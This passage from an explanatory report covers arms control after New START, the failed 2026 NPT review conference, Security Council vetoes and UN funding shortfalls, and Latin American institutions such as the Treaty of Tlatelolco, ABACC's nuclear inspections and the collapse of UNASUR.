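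Russia blamed American hostility when it suspended New START. Its foreign ministry said the United States was seeking Russia's "strategic defeat" in Ukraine and that circumstances had changed fundamentally since 2010. It also accused Washington of breaking the treaty's numerical limits, which Washington denied. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, Putin said Russia would resume full implementation only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and if France and Britain, which also have nuclear weapons, joined arms control talks.

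Missile defence is an older Russian grievance. When Russia signed New START, it declared that the treaty could last only if the United States did not build up its missile defences. The United States replied that it would keep improving them. Neither statement was binding. Russian planners worry that after an American first strike, interceptors would have to stop only the surviving Russian missiles. The interceptors matter more if Russia starts with fewer missiles, a connection the two governments acknowledged in the treaty's preamble.

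American officials explain the end of the limits by citing Russian violations, new Russian weapons that New START did not cover, and above all China. China has never accepted limits on its long-range nuclear weapons, and its arsenal has grown to more than 600 warheads. The first Trump administration wanted to replace New START with a treaty that included China and covered every type of nuclear weapon. China refuses to join such a treaty, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

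A treaty with equal limits for the United States, Russia and China would allow China to build several times as many warheads as it has, while unequal limits would legally bind it to a smaller arsenal than the others. American planners have a related problem, because the Pentagon concluded in 2022 that the United States would soon face two major nuclear rivals for the first time. Two countries can have equal arsenals, but three cannot each match the other two combined. If each has 1,000 warheads, each faces 2,000, and if one then builds up to 2,000 to match its rivals, they each face 3,000.

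In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits for one more year if the United States did the same. Trump said in October that this sounded "like a good idea". In January he told the *New York Times*, "We'll just do a better agreement", according to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear risks.

Americans were divided over the offer. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, warned senators that Russia could add warheads to its missiles faster than the United States could, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. On the other side, Mast (2026), the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio that New START constrained the United States while Russia "repeatedly and blatantly violated the treaty."

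The United States and Russia may have informally agreed to keep to the limits for a short time. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a press report that American envoys had made a handshake agreement with the Russians to do so for six months. Later in February, a State Department official said he knew of no such understanding, according to *No ‘Gentlemen’s Agreement’ With Russia on Maintaining New START Limits*. If there was such an agreement, the six months ended without talks. In August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) cited a source who said that the two countries had no dialogue on the subject and that Moscow saw no point in making new proposals.

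### Cheating or a changed balance of power

Mast's letter states the common view in Washington that these treaties failed because Russia cheated. Others think the treaties failed because they suited a balance of power that no longer exists. If cheating was the cause, Russia's violations should have come before the wish to leave and been serious enough to defeat the treaties' purpose.

The United States seems to have left the INF Treaty both because Russia was violating it and because the Trump administration wanted to be free of its limits. American officials had complained for almost five years about a Russian missile of the kind the treaty banned, and NATO governments came to agree with them. Yet Obama had made the same accusation and stayed in the treaty. Trump also wanted to answer China's missiles, and the United States tested a ground-launched missile of the banned range within three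 weeks of leaving.

Neither explanation accounts very well for the US withdrawal from Open Skies. Russia restricted flights over only a few areas, European allies wanted the United States to stay, and China was not involved. American satellites already supplied most of the information the flights did, so the United States lost little by leaving.

The order of events counts against the view that Russian cheating ended New START. American officials were already raising doubts about the treaty in 2019, over China and over Russia's new weapons, but the State Department did not find Russia in violation until January 2023. The expiry date had been in the text since 2010. Cheating better explains why the United States did not take up Putin's offer to observe the limits for an extra year, since Russia had ended the inspections that would have made its promise more credible. But the State Department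 was confident that Russia had not gone far above the limits, and when the administration let the offer lapse, it talked mainly about a better deal that would include China.

Russia's violations therefore explain why verification collapsed, and China's growth largely explains why Washington did not want the old limits back. The balance of power explains less about Moscow's conduct. Russia still had rough parity with the United States in 2023, when it suspended the treaty over a war it had started.

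In 2002 the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had restricted missile defences for 30 years, because it wanted to build defences that the treaty banned, not because anyone had cheated.

### The 2026 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Almost every state belongs to the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The five nuclear-armed members promise to pursue disarmament. Cuts under New START were the best evidence that two of them, the United States and Russia, were keeping that promise. New START expired less than three months before NPT members met in New York to review progress.

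Diplomats from 130 states met for four weeks at the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) but did not agree on a final document. On 22 May the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced that his eight-page draft did not have consensus. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) traces much of the trouble to a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. According to diplomats, the United States insisted on keeping the sentence. Iran refused to accept it, and also objected that the draft no longer included an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. Viet never submitted the draft for adoption, so no state formally blocked it.

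This was the third failure in a row. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant.

Viet called the latest failure "disastrous for this regime". Russia did not consider it a tragedy, according to RIA Novosti's *МИД не считает трагедией отсутствие документа на конференции по ДНЯО* (2026). The failure changed nothing in law, because the treaty has no end date and its obligations do not depend on a final document.

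It is also unclear how deep the disagreement goes. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, noted that all three conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue and argued that these meetings should stop focusing on such issues. Dropping them may not be enough to secure agreement, because Viet said that more than one section of his draft was in difficulty. In November, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful use of nuclear technology.

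### What the three leaders said at Shenzhen

Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in the Chinese city of Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, in the first summit of the three largest nuclear powers. In the last of four short points in the official text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they repeated a Cold War maxim: "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised a dialogue among their countries on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

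Trump, Xi and Putin set no date for it and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Trump, who also discussed AI with Xi, said giving up nuclear weapons was "not an easy thing to do". Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply. Xi repeated his call to ban and eliminate nuclear weapons, according to Croucher's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026).

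Reagan and Gorbachev agreed on the sentence about nuclear war in Geneva in 1985. The five nuclear-armed members of the NPT repeated it on 3 January 2022, 52 days before Russia invaded Ukraine. The 2022 statement went further than the one from Shenzhen, because it also named a world without nuclear weapons as the goal. In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), the group's director, Daryl Kimball, pointed out that the same five countries have had a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results in arms control. At Shenzhen, Xi for the first time put his name to a dialogue among the three countries, after years of refusing three-way talks on cuts, but this commits him to very little.

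### Restraint without a treaty

Each government can now deploy as many long-range weapons as it wants. The quickest way to expand is to put more warheads on existing missiles. To meet the treaty's limits, the United States closed four of the 24 launch tubes on each of its missile submarines, and Lewis thinks the navy could reopen them fairly easily. Across 14 submarines, that would add 56 tubes, which could hold up to 448 warheads at eight per missile, if the navy had enough missiles to fill them. Russia could also add warheads, and neither country would have to tell the other.

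Moscow said in February that it would stay within the old limits as long as Washington did. Such a promise can hold for a while because each government knows that the other could match a build-up. But it is fragile, because without agreed definitions the two sides may count different things, and without inspections each has to guess what the other's missiles carry.

Some habits and smaller agreements remain. A 1988 agreement requires the two countries to notify each other before launching long-range ballistic missiles, and Russia said in 2023 that it would keep doing so. Both still use satellites to monitor each other's silos, submarines and airfields, although New START's ban on interfering with those satellites has ended. The United States has not conducted a full-scale nuclear test since 1992, but that restraint has weakened. In 2025 Trump ordered the Pentagon to resume testing "on an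 equal basis" with Russia and China, and a senior State Department official has not ruled out an underground explosion.

Kimball proposes that the five powers freeze the size of their nuclear forces while they negotiate, and add no warheads to the missiles they have. Satellites could check a freeze on silos, submarines and bombers, but for warheads the governments would have to let inspectors back in or take one another's word.

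## The United Nations: vetoes, unpaid dues and the loss of consensus

The UN Charter, unlike New START, has no expiry date, and all 193 members have stayed. But they agree less often than they did a decade ago, and the largest contributor is billions of dollars behind on its dues. The Security Council has 15 members and can bind every state, for example by imposing sanctions. The General Assembly gives each state one vote, and its resolutions are mostly recommendations.

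### How a veto works

The Council's permanent members are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The other ten members serve two-year terms. A resolution needs at least nine votes in favour, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it. A permanent member's abstention does not block a resolution, and the veto does not apply to procedural questions.

These rules decided two votes on Western Sahara on 30 October 2026. Morocco annexed the territory, a former Spanish colony, in 1975. A UN mission had monitored a ceasefire there since 1991, and its mandate was about to run out. A US draft resolution proposed closing the mission in April 2027 and endorsing autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty as the only feasible solution. According to The Rio Times' *Russia Vetoes US Sahara Draft Backed by 11* (2026), the draft won 11 votes, but Russia vetoed it.

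Russia then proposed a simple one-year extension, which got three votes in favour, one against and 11 abstentions. It needed nine votes in favour to pass, so the American vote against it did not count as a veto. Lederer (2026) reported in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* that the mission would end the next day. Either draft would have extended it by at least six months, but a mandate lapses if the Council does not renew it.

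The major powers made the veto a condition of founding the UN. Any member of the League of Nations Council could block action, and the major powers wanted to keep that power for themselves. When smaller states objected in 1945, the American senator Tom Connally told them they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but also that they had torn up the Charter, and he then ripped up his copy. *Living with the Veto* (2026), by the research group Security Council Report, argues that abolition is unlikely because all five permanent members would have to ratify it.

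### Vetoes and resolutions since 2010

The veto figures below come from SCProcedure's *Vetoes of draft resolutions and proposed amendments* (2025). Each blocked proposal counts once, even if two permanent members vetoed it. The Council numbers its resolutions consecutively, so their yearly totals are easy to check.

| Year | Proposals vetoed | Resolutions adopted |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 0 | 59 |
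| 2011 | 2 | 66 |
| 2012 | 2 | 53 |
| 2013 | 0 | 47 |
| 2014 | 2 | 63 |
| 2015 | 2 | 64 |
| 2016 | 2 | 77 |
| 2017 | 6 | 61 |
| 2018 | 3 | 54 |
| 2019 | 3 | 52 |
| 2020 | 3 | 57 |
| 2021 | 1 | 57 |
| 2022 | 4 | 54 |
| 2023 | 6 | 50 |
| 2024 | 7 | 46 |
| 2025 | 4 | 44 |

Permanent members vetoed at least three more drafts between April and October 2026.

Neither column reliably measures deadlock. The Council adopted only 47 resolutions in 2013, when nobody cast a veto. In 2025 vetoes fell, yet the Council adopted the fewest resolutions since 1991. The threat of a veto can also keep a draft from reaching a vote. Some members spent months in 2025 seeking a resolution or formal statement on Myanmar's civil war and gave up, largely because China and Russia resisted.

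The share of resolutions that all 15 Security Council members support is better evidence. Security Council Report's *January 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2025) puts it at 83.9 per cent for 2014 to 2023, 65.2 per cent for 2024 and 61.4 per cent for 2025. Press statements, which require all 15 members to agree, fell from an average of 88 a year from 2013 to 2022 to 34 in 2025. Members also took until 29 May 2025 to agree on who would chair the committees that oversee sanctions and other work that year, the longest delay on record.

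### Syria, Ukraine and Gaza

Of the 47 proposals vetoed from 2011 to 2025, 37 concerned Syria, Ukraine, or Israel and the Palestinians. In each conflict, a permanent member was either fighting or protecting a government that was.

Russia, the main military backer of Bashar al-Assad's government, vetoed 18 Security Council drafts on Syria, and China joined it on ten of them. In 2022 and 2023, Russia vetoed drafts on humanitarian aid across Syria's border. Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and in 2025 Syria was one of the few subjects on which the Council showed considerable unity. This suggests that Russia's stake in Assad was the main cause of the earlier deadlock.

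Russia vetoed a Security Council draft resolution on its invasion of Ukraine the day after the invasion began. The UN Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain, but only in votes on peaceful settlement, and members have stopped applying the rule. After the veto, the Council referred the matter to the General Assembly by a procedural vote, which Russia could not veto.

In February 2025 the United States proposed a short resolution that called for a swift end to the war in Ukraine but didn't mention Ukraine's territorial integrity. The General Assembly added that language and adopted the amended draft. Later that day, European members of the Security Council tried to add it there too, but Russia vetoed their amendments. The Council then passed the original text, with all five European members abstaining.

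The United States vetoed six Security Council drafts on Gaza between October 2023 and September 2025. Brazil wrote the first, and all 14 other members supported the last three. The ten elected members jointly wrote the two 2025 drafts. Russia and China vetoed two other drafts, including one in March 2024. In November 2025 the Council adopted a resolution, written by the United States, that endorsed an American peace plan. The vote was 13 to none, with China and Russia abstaining.

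The same pattern has spread to Venezuela and Iran. An emergency meeting in January 2026 on the American capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, produced no resolution, according to CIVICUS's *UN Security Council*. In March, after American and Israeli strikes on Iran started a war, the Council condemned Iran's attacks on its Gulf neighbours. But in April Russia and China vetoed a draft resolution on reopening the Strait of Hormuz, which its sponsors had repeatedly weakened in the hope that the two would abstain, according to Associated Press' *Russia and China veto watered-down UN resolution* (2026).

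Divisions in the Security Council usually block new rules, but members also disagree about which existing sanctions on Iran are in force. Britain, France and Germany moved to restore UN sanctions in September 2025, while Russia and China hold that those sanctions ended permanently in October 2025. In September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an extension for the panel of experts that monitors the sanctions, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026).

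Other states have tried to discourage vetoes. France and Mexico asked the permanent members to give up the veto in cases of mass atrocity, and 107 states have signed on, but France is the only permanent member to do so. Since 2022 the General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of a veto, unless it is already holding an emergency session on the subject. Every government that has cast a veto under this rule has chosen to speak at these meetings. The meetings have not visibly deterred vetoes, since the number of blocked proposals rose in both 2023 and 2024. After the Iran veto the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, conceded that the debates "cannot substitute" for Council action, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026).

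### Unpaid dues and departures

Each UN member must pay a fixed share of the organization's budgets. The United States is supposed to pay 26 per cent of peacekeeping costs, China 24 per cent and Russia 2.5 per cent. On 15 November 2025, the United States owed $2.37 billion in unpaid peacekeeping dues, China $697 million and Russia $193 million, according to Security Council Report.

The American debt equals about two years of dues. Russia's is small in dollars but equals more than a year and a half of its dues. China owed less than eight months of dues, which may reflect late payment more than refusal. The United States had also not paid its $820 million share of the UN's regular budget by late December, according to IANS's *Veto-induced inertia lost peace-making initiatives, but UN still retained influence* (2025).

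In October 2025, Secretary-General António Guterres announced a 15 per cent cut in peacekeeping spending and said a quarter of the uniformed personnel would go home. The UN also cut staff and moved operations to cheaper cities. The shortage of money was still limiting peace operations and humanitarian relief in March 2026.

The United States has influence over the missions whether or not it pays. In 2025 it pushed to close the mission in Lebanon, whose final mandate ends on 31 December 2026. The Council also agreed to its request to narrow the work of the mission that monitors Colombia's 2016 peace agreement. That mission no longer checks that people convicted by the country's special peace court carry out their sentences, or tracks whether the agreement's promises to ethnic minorities are kept.

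The United States left the World Health Organization (WHO) in January 2026. The WHO had to slash its budget and workforce, according to The Globalist's *The New Era of Bilateral Transactionalism* (2026). Argentina had announced in February 2025 that it would leave too. Argentina's dues are under 1 per cent of the total, so its departure matters mainly as a sign that another government was willing to follow Washington. By contrast, Gowan noted in 2018 that no country had followed the first Trump administration out of the Paris agreement, and that most states had increased their support for the institutions it attacked.

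Most states have again stayed in the UN, and much of its work continues. In 2025 the Council renewed the mandates of eight of the UN's 11 peacekeeping operations, and the other three have no end date. Those eight include the missions in Western Sahara and Lebanon, so the count for 2026 will be lower. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, health workers had four laboratories testing for Ebola within a month of starting their response to the 2026 outbreak. At the General Assembly's annual debate in September, 128 of the 194 delegations that spoke, including observers, raised AI, up from five four years earlier, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026).

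### From consensus to recorded votes

The General Assembly can adopt a resolution by majority, but members often seek consensus and adopt it without a vote. Consensus matters because a recommendation has little legal force, so much of its weight comes from the number of governments behind it. A member that dislikes the text can ask for a recorded vote but, unlike at the WTO, cannot block it.

On 24 November 2026 the Assembly's economic committee approved 12 draft resolutions, nine of them by vote, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves 12 draft resolutions on development* (2026). In five of the nine votes the United States was the only country against. The subjects included food security, urban development and help for small island states, with the draft on small island states passing by 182 votes to one. A draft on investment passed by 181 to one. The American delegate objected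 to its language on climate, diversity and gender and said the text conflicted with US sovereignty.

One day in one committee cannot establish a trend, and some of the disagreements are old. A call for a "new international economic order", which developing countries first demanded in the 1970s, passed by 130 votes to 51. On a draft about international tax cooperation, 53 members abstained, and Argentina, Israel and the United States voted against. But the five votes in which the United States stood alone are different, because the other members were close to the consensus they used to seek.

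### The pandemic declaration

The Assembly adopted a declaration on pandemics without a vote in 2023, and members planned to do the same with a new one on 25 September 2026. The United States and a few other states objected, so the text went back to the Assembly for a vote.

The General Assembly adopted the pandemic declaration on 12 October by 153 votes to three. Argentina, Israel and the United States voted against, New Zealand and Paraguay abstained, and the remaining 35 members did not vote. Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts pandemic declaration, but not by consensus* (2026) reports that the United States objected to what its representative called "divisive ideologies that lack definitional consensus" and to passages on unfinished negotiations at the WHO. Chile's representative argued that no country can deal alone with "a threat that knows no borders".

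The non-binding declaration calls for closer cooperation and welcomes the Pandemic Agreement, a treaty that WHO members adopted in 2025. Governments cannot yet sign it because they have not finished an annex on sharing pathogens. Under the annex, countries that provide samples and genetic data would receive a share of the resulting vaccines, treatments and tests.

Without the United States, 153 governments can still improve their own laboratories and warn one another of outbreaks, and each gains from what the others do. They would find it harder to replace American money at the WHO. The pathogen system would also be weaker, because the treaty would not bind the United States and the large vaccine makers based there could choose whether to take part. A majority without the United States would have even less leverage over AI, since most of the computing power is American.

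American opposition is also only part of the reason the treaty is stuck. In the talks on the annex, developing countries are at odds with some rich European states as well as the United States. No European state voted against the declaration, which urges everyone to finish the annex. Adopting the declaration by majority vote let its supporters keep language that Washington disliked, but it left their own dispute over the annex's terms unresolved. The WHO's members will take up the annex again in May 2027.

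## Latin America's record: nuclear inspections that lasted and regional bodies that stalled

Latin American governments have also built their own institutions, in which the major powers have no vote. A 1967 treaty still keeps nuclear weapons out of the region, and Argentina and Brazil still inspect each other's nuclear plants through a joint agency. Governments later set up two bodies for general political cooperation, the Union of South American Nations (UNASUR) and the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States (CELAC). Most of UNASUR's members had left or stopped taking part by 2020. CELAC still meets, but its members struggle to agree on anything controversial.

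### A treaty that began among the willing

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 showed Latin American governments that nuclear weapons in one country could endanger the whole region. Mexico led the talks that followed, and the Treaty of Tlatelolco opened for signature in Mexico City in February 1967. Its members may not test, make or acquire nuclear weapons, or let anyone else station them on their territory.

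The treaty's text, in OPANAL's *Treaty of Tlatelolco* (2002), lists four conditions for entry into force. (OPANAL is the small agency in Mexico City that oversees the treaty.)

- Every state in the region ratifies the treaty.
- Outside countries with territories in the region ratify a first protocol.
- All nuclear-armed powers ratify a second protocol.
- Members conclude inspection agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

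On these terms, a single government could have held up the treaty for everyone, but Article 29 let each signatory waive any or all of the conditions. As soon as a state waived them all, the treaty took effect between it and the others that had done the same. Once the treaty was in force for 11 states, they were to set up the agency. Barbados became the eleventh on 25 April 1969, according to the dates listed under *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America* in Verdragenbank, a Dutch government database.

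The clause also suited governments that were not ready to be bound by the treaty. Brazil was the second country to ratify, in January 1968, but it did not waive the conditions, so the treaty did not bind it for another 26 years.

| State | Signed | Ratified | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 1967 | 1967 | 1967 |
| Brazil | 1967 | 1968 | 1994 |
| Chile | 1967 | 1974 | 1994 |
| Argentina | 1967 | 1994 | 1994 |
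| Cuba | 1995 | 2002 | 2002 |

Without the waiver, the treaty could not have taken effect anywhere before Cuba ratified it in October 2002, more than 35 years after it opened for signature. The waiver let it start earlier, but for its first quarter-century the treaty did not bind Argentina or Brazil, the two countries in the region most able to build a bomb.

OPANAL's *Contribution of the Agency for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2025), a submission to a UN study, mainly credits amendments that members adopted between 1990 and 1992 with bringing Argentina, Brazil and Chile into the treaty. The most important amendments simplified the inspection system and left special inspections to the IAEA. OPANAL is judging its own work, and the timing suggests another cause. Civilian governments had replaced military rule in Argentina and Brazil during the 1980s, and the two countries agreed to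 inspect each other in 1991, three years before the treaty bound them. The amendments probably made it easier to join a treaty whose main demand both governments had already accepted.

OPANAL's members can act without consensus. Amendments, budgets and changes to the inspection system require a two-thirds majority of those voting, and most other decisions require a simple majority.

### What the outside powers promised

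The first protocol covers the territories that France, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States hold in the region. All four have ratified it, most recently France in 1992. Under the second, nuclear-armed states promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the treaty's members. China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States had ratified it by 1979.

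The second protocol does not allow reservations, but all these powers except China attached declarations that OPANAL regards as reservations in effect. France and Russia do not recognize the full ocean area defined in the treaty. Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States reserve their position in case a member commits aggression with the support of a nuclear power. OPANAL has sent each of the four governments proposals for adjusting its declaration, but all have answered that they have no plans to change or withdraw their declarations, so their legal promise to the region remains qualified.

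OPANAL depends on the IAEA for inspections, and all 33 states in the region have agreements with the IAEA. Members also owe OPANAL a report every six months confirming that nothing forbidden has happened on their territory. Many send it late, which OPANAL blames on the number of ministries involved. OPANAL is also short of money and has no permanent headquarters.

### How Argentina and Brazil check each other

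Brazil ran a covert nuclear weapons programme from 1975 until the late 1980s, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005). José Sarney, president when civilian rule returned, later confirmed that the military had wanted a bomb to counter Argentina. Squassoni and Fite's *Brazil as Litmus Test* recounts that Argentina had its own nuclear plants outside international inspection, and that each country hid work of possible military use from the other.

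In July 1991 Brazil and Argentina agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes. They created the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) to check that both kept to the agreement. Argentine inspectors visit Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors visit Argentine ones. The inspectors work mostly in their own country's nuclear sector, so they know how such plants run, and ABACC calls them up for particular missions.

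ABACC gives Argentina and Brazil equal weight. Each country names two of the four commissioners who govern the agency and six of its 12 professional staff, and the two top officials swap posts every year.

The basic method is bookkeeping. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of uranium, receives 50 and ships out 60. Its books should show 90 kilograms. If inspectors weigh and sample what is there and find 89.8, the missing 0.2 kilograms is "material unaccounted for". They then judge whether measurement error could explain the gap or somebody may have removed uranium. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved material already counted.

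Inspectors also check that plants match the designs their operators have declared, because a hidden pipe could divert uranium before anyone measured it. In 2024 ABACC made 61 of these design visits and carried out 112 inspections, 17 of them unannounced, according to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025). The inspectors took 1,581 measurements on site, collected 49 samples of nuclear material for laboratory analysis and applied 1,265 seals. The agency found no evidence that either country had broken the agreement.

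Brazil had 25 of the 75 facilities on ABACC's list that year, but accounted for 387 of the 543 days inspectors worked and 15 of the 17 unannounced inspections. One reason was that Brazil was moving spent fuel from its Angra 2 power station into dry storage between April and September, and inspectors had to be there almost continuously.

ABACC reports that it carried out 119 inspections in 2025. Marzo (2025), one of its two top officials, told a disarmament meeting that by April of that year it had done more than 3,500 in total, including more than 350 without notice. ABACC completed its full annual plan even during the pandemic, when inspections under New START stopped and never resumed.

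ABACC's inspections have also continued as planned despite bad relations between Presidents Javier Milei of Argentina and Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil, who have been openly hostile to each other since Milei's election campaign in 2023. But ABACC has an easier task than New START had, since neither country has nuclear weapons to hide and both decided before inspections began to give up the option of building them.

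### Dividing the work with the IAEA

Other governments had little reason to trust two former rivals to vouch for each other, so in December 1991 Argentina, Brazil and ABACC signed an agreement with the IAEA that took effect in March 1994. The *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (Centre for International Law, 1991) covers all nuclear material in both countries and rules out "other nuclear explosive devices" as well as weapons. This closed a gap in the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which allows explosions for peaceful purposes under certain conditions.

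The work runs as follows:

1. Plant operators keep records, and the two governments report to ABACC on the basis of them.
2. ABACC keeps central accounts for both countries and sends the IAEA a list of changes every month.
3. The two agencies each examine the design of a plant and agree in advance how much inspection it needs.
4. Their inspectors coordinate visits and take samples together, from the same randomly chosen items.
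5. The IAEA makes its own measurements and draws its own conclusions.

The IAEA has to take ABACC's work into account and avoid repeating it unnecessarily, but it does not have to accept any of ABACC's findings without checking them. If it cannot confirm that all the nuclear material is still in peaceful use, its board can report this to the UN Security Council.

The parties can take most other disputes to a tribunal of five arbitrators. The IAEA names two, ABACC and the two countries together name two, and those four choose the chair. If either side fails to name its arbitrators within 30 days, the other can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to name them, so neither side can disable the tribunal by leaving its seats empty, as the United States did with the WTO's Appellate Body.

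A committee of all four parties must meet at least once a year to review how the arrangement is working. The committee held its twenty-fourth meeting in Rio de Janeiro on 3 November 2026.

### The dispute over Resende

The arrangement faced its hardest test in 2004, when Brazil was about to open a uranium enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro. Such plants are sensitive because the centrifuges that make fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs. IAEA inspectors arrived in April and could not see many of the centrifuge components. Brazil limited them to working around the plant and monitoring the uranium going in and out, according to the Arms Control Association.

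Brazil said its centrifuges used an original design with two magnetic bearings and that foreign inspectors might reveal the design to competitors. The IAEA wanted to see more of the machines to make sure nobody could divert uranium from them. The dispute raised more suspicion because the world had just learned of Iran's secret enrichment programme and of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's sales of centrifuge technology.

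*Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle*, by the Wisconsin Project, an American group that tracks the spread of weapons technology, makes the case against Brazil. If panels hide the centrifuges, inspectors can measure only the uranium that enters and leaves, and have to work out the rest. The same rate of error that leaves 0.2 kilograms unexplained in a small pilot plant would leave 20 kilograms unexplained in a plant handling a hundred times as much uranium, and a theft could go unnoticed. The group also suspected that Brazil was hiding where the design came from, since a German centrifuge expert had been living there. Brazil's science minister said the technology was entirely Brazilian.

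In October Brazil let inspectors see the pipes and valves but kept other parts behind panels. Brazil and the IAEA reached an agreement in principle the next month. According to Squassoni and Fite, Brazil could cover the bearings in the first section of the plant but had to redesign the centrifuge casings for later sections. The IAEA would add seals, cameras or similar measures where uranium gas enters and leaves the machines. The agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, was confident that this would allow "credible inspections" and still protect commercial secrets.

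Outsiders learned less about Resende under the compromise than they wanted, but it put the plant under regular inspection within months and without arbitration. The 1991 agreement had helped by accepting that some secrets were legitimate. It lets a country show sensitive designs to the IAEA on the country's own premises without handing over copies, and inspectors can measure what enters and leaves a secret process without seeing the process itself. ABACC and the IAEA still inspect Resende, and in December 2025 six inspectors from each trained there and in Rio de Janeiro, according to ABACC (2025).

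### The Additional Protocol and the submarine

The four-party agreement is best at accounting for material that governments have declared. Since 1997, the IAEA has also offered countries an Additional Protocol, which helps inspectors look for secret sites by giving them more information and access to more places. Neither Argentina nor Brazil has accepted it. In 2004, Brazil's foreign minister, Celso Amorim, said the country would delay signing because it did not want to reveal its technological advances, according to EBC's *Amorim* (2004).

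Brazil now objects on principle. Its delegation told the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that such protocols are voluntary and that governments should take account of checks that already work (Brazil, 2026). It also complains that nuclear-armed states ask others to accept more inspections while neglecting their own promise to disarm. Other governments disagree. Japan's *IAEA11月理事会(議題5(e) 海軍原子力推進(ブラジル))ステートメント*, a statement to the IAEA's board in November 2025, described the protocol as part of the current standard of verification and urged all states to adopt it.

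Brazil is right that the treaty does not require the protocol. But the IAEA's consistent finding that nobody has diverted *declared* material, which Brazil cites, does not address the worry about undeclared material. ABACC's unannounced inspections do not address it either, because they take place at plants already declared.

Brazil's planned nuclear-powered submarine would be harder to inspect, because its reactor would use enriched uranium and inspectors cannot follow the vessel to sea or study a secret military reactor. Article 13 of the four-party agreement allows nuclear material to be used in submarines under special procedures, which replace the normal ones while the fuel is powering the vessel. Brazil has to tell the IAEA the total quantity and composition of the fuel, but the IAEA has no right to approve the project or see classified details. In theory, a government could use such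 an exemption to hide uranium from inspectors and put it into a weapon.

Brazil says the submarine will carry only conventional weapons and run on low-enriched uranium, which is unsuitable for a bomb without further enrichment. Brazil (2022) reports that it sent the IAEA its first proposal for special procedures in May 2022. Four years later the two sides were still consulting regularly.

### How UNASUR emptied

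All 12 independent South American states signed UNASUR's founding treaty in Brasília in 2008, when left-leaning presidents governed most of them. UNASUR had councils on subjects such as defence and health, but presidents ran it largely through summits, so it could act quickly when they agreed. In 2008 they met within days of deadly violence in Bolivia and backed its elected government, and in 2010 UNASUR helped Colombia and Venezuela restore relations.

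UNASUR made decisions by consensus, including the choice of a secretary-general to run its small secretariat in Quito. Ernesto Samper, a former president of Colombia, left the post in January 2017. Argentina proposed one of its diplomats, José Octavio Bordón, to succeed him, but Venezuela and its allies would not accept him. In April 2018 Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Paraguay and Peru suspended their participation, citing the lack of a secretary-general.

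UNASUR split mainly because its members' governments had changed, rather than because of the vacancy. Voters and legislatures had replaced several of the left-wing governments that built it. The new ones regarded Nicolás Maduro's government in Venezuela as a dictatorship and saw little value in an organization where he could block decisions. Colombia gave formal notice of withdrawal in August 2018. Ecuador, Argentina, Brazil, Uruguay and others followed by early 2020, and Ecuador took back the headquarters building.

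In 2019 conservative and centrist presidents launched PROSUR to replace UNASUR, with almost no permanent structure. It faded too when the left returned to power in several countries. Both bodies depended on presidents with similar politics, who seldom hold office at the same time for long in South America. Under Jair Bolsonaro, Brazil left UNASUR but continued its work in ABACC without interruption, because most of that work is technical and a new president does not have to set the agenda.

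Brazil and Argentina announced in 2023 that they would return to UNASUR. Lula invited South America's leaders to Brasília that May, hoping to revive regional cooperation, but the presidents of Chile and Uruguay publicly objected to his defence of Maduro. The meeting produced a contact group of foreign ministers but no agreement to relaunch UNASUR. Milei, who took office in Argentina that December, had no interest in the project. At the start of 2026, UNASUR's treaty was still in force, but the organization had been without a secretary-general for nine years and had held no regular summit since 2014, which makes it close to what Gray calls a zombie.

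### Why CELAC struggles to agree

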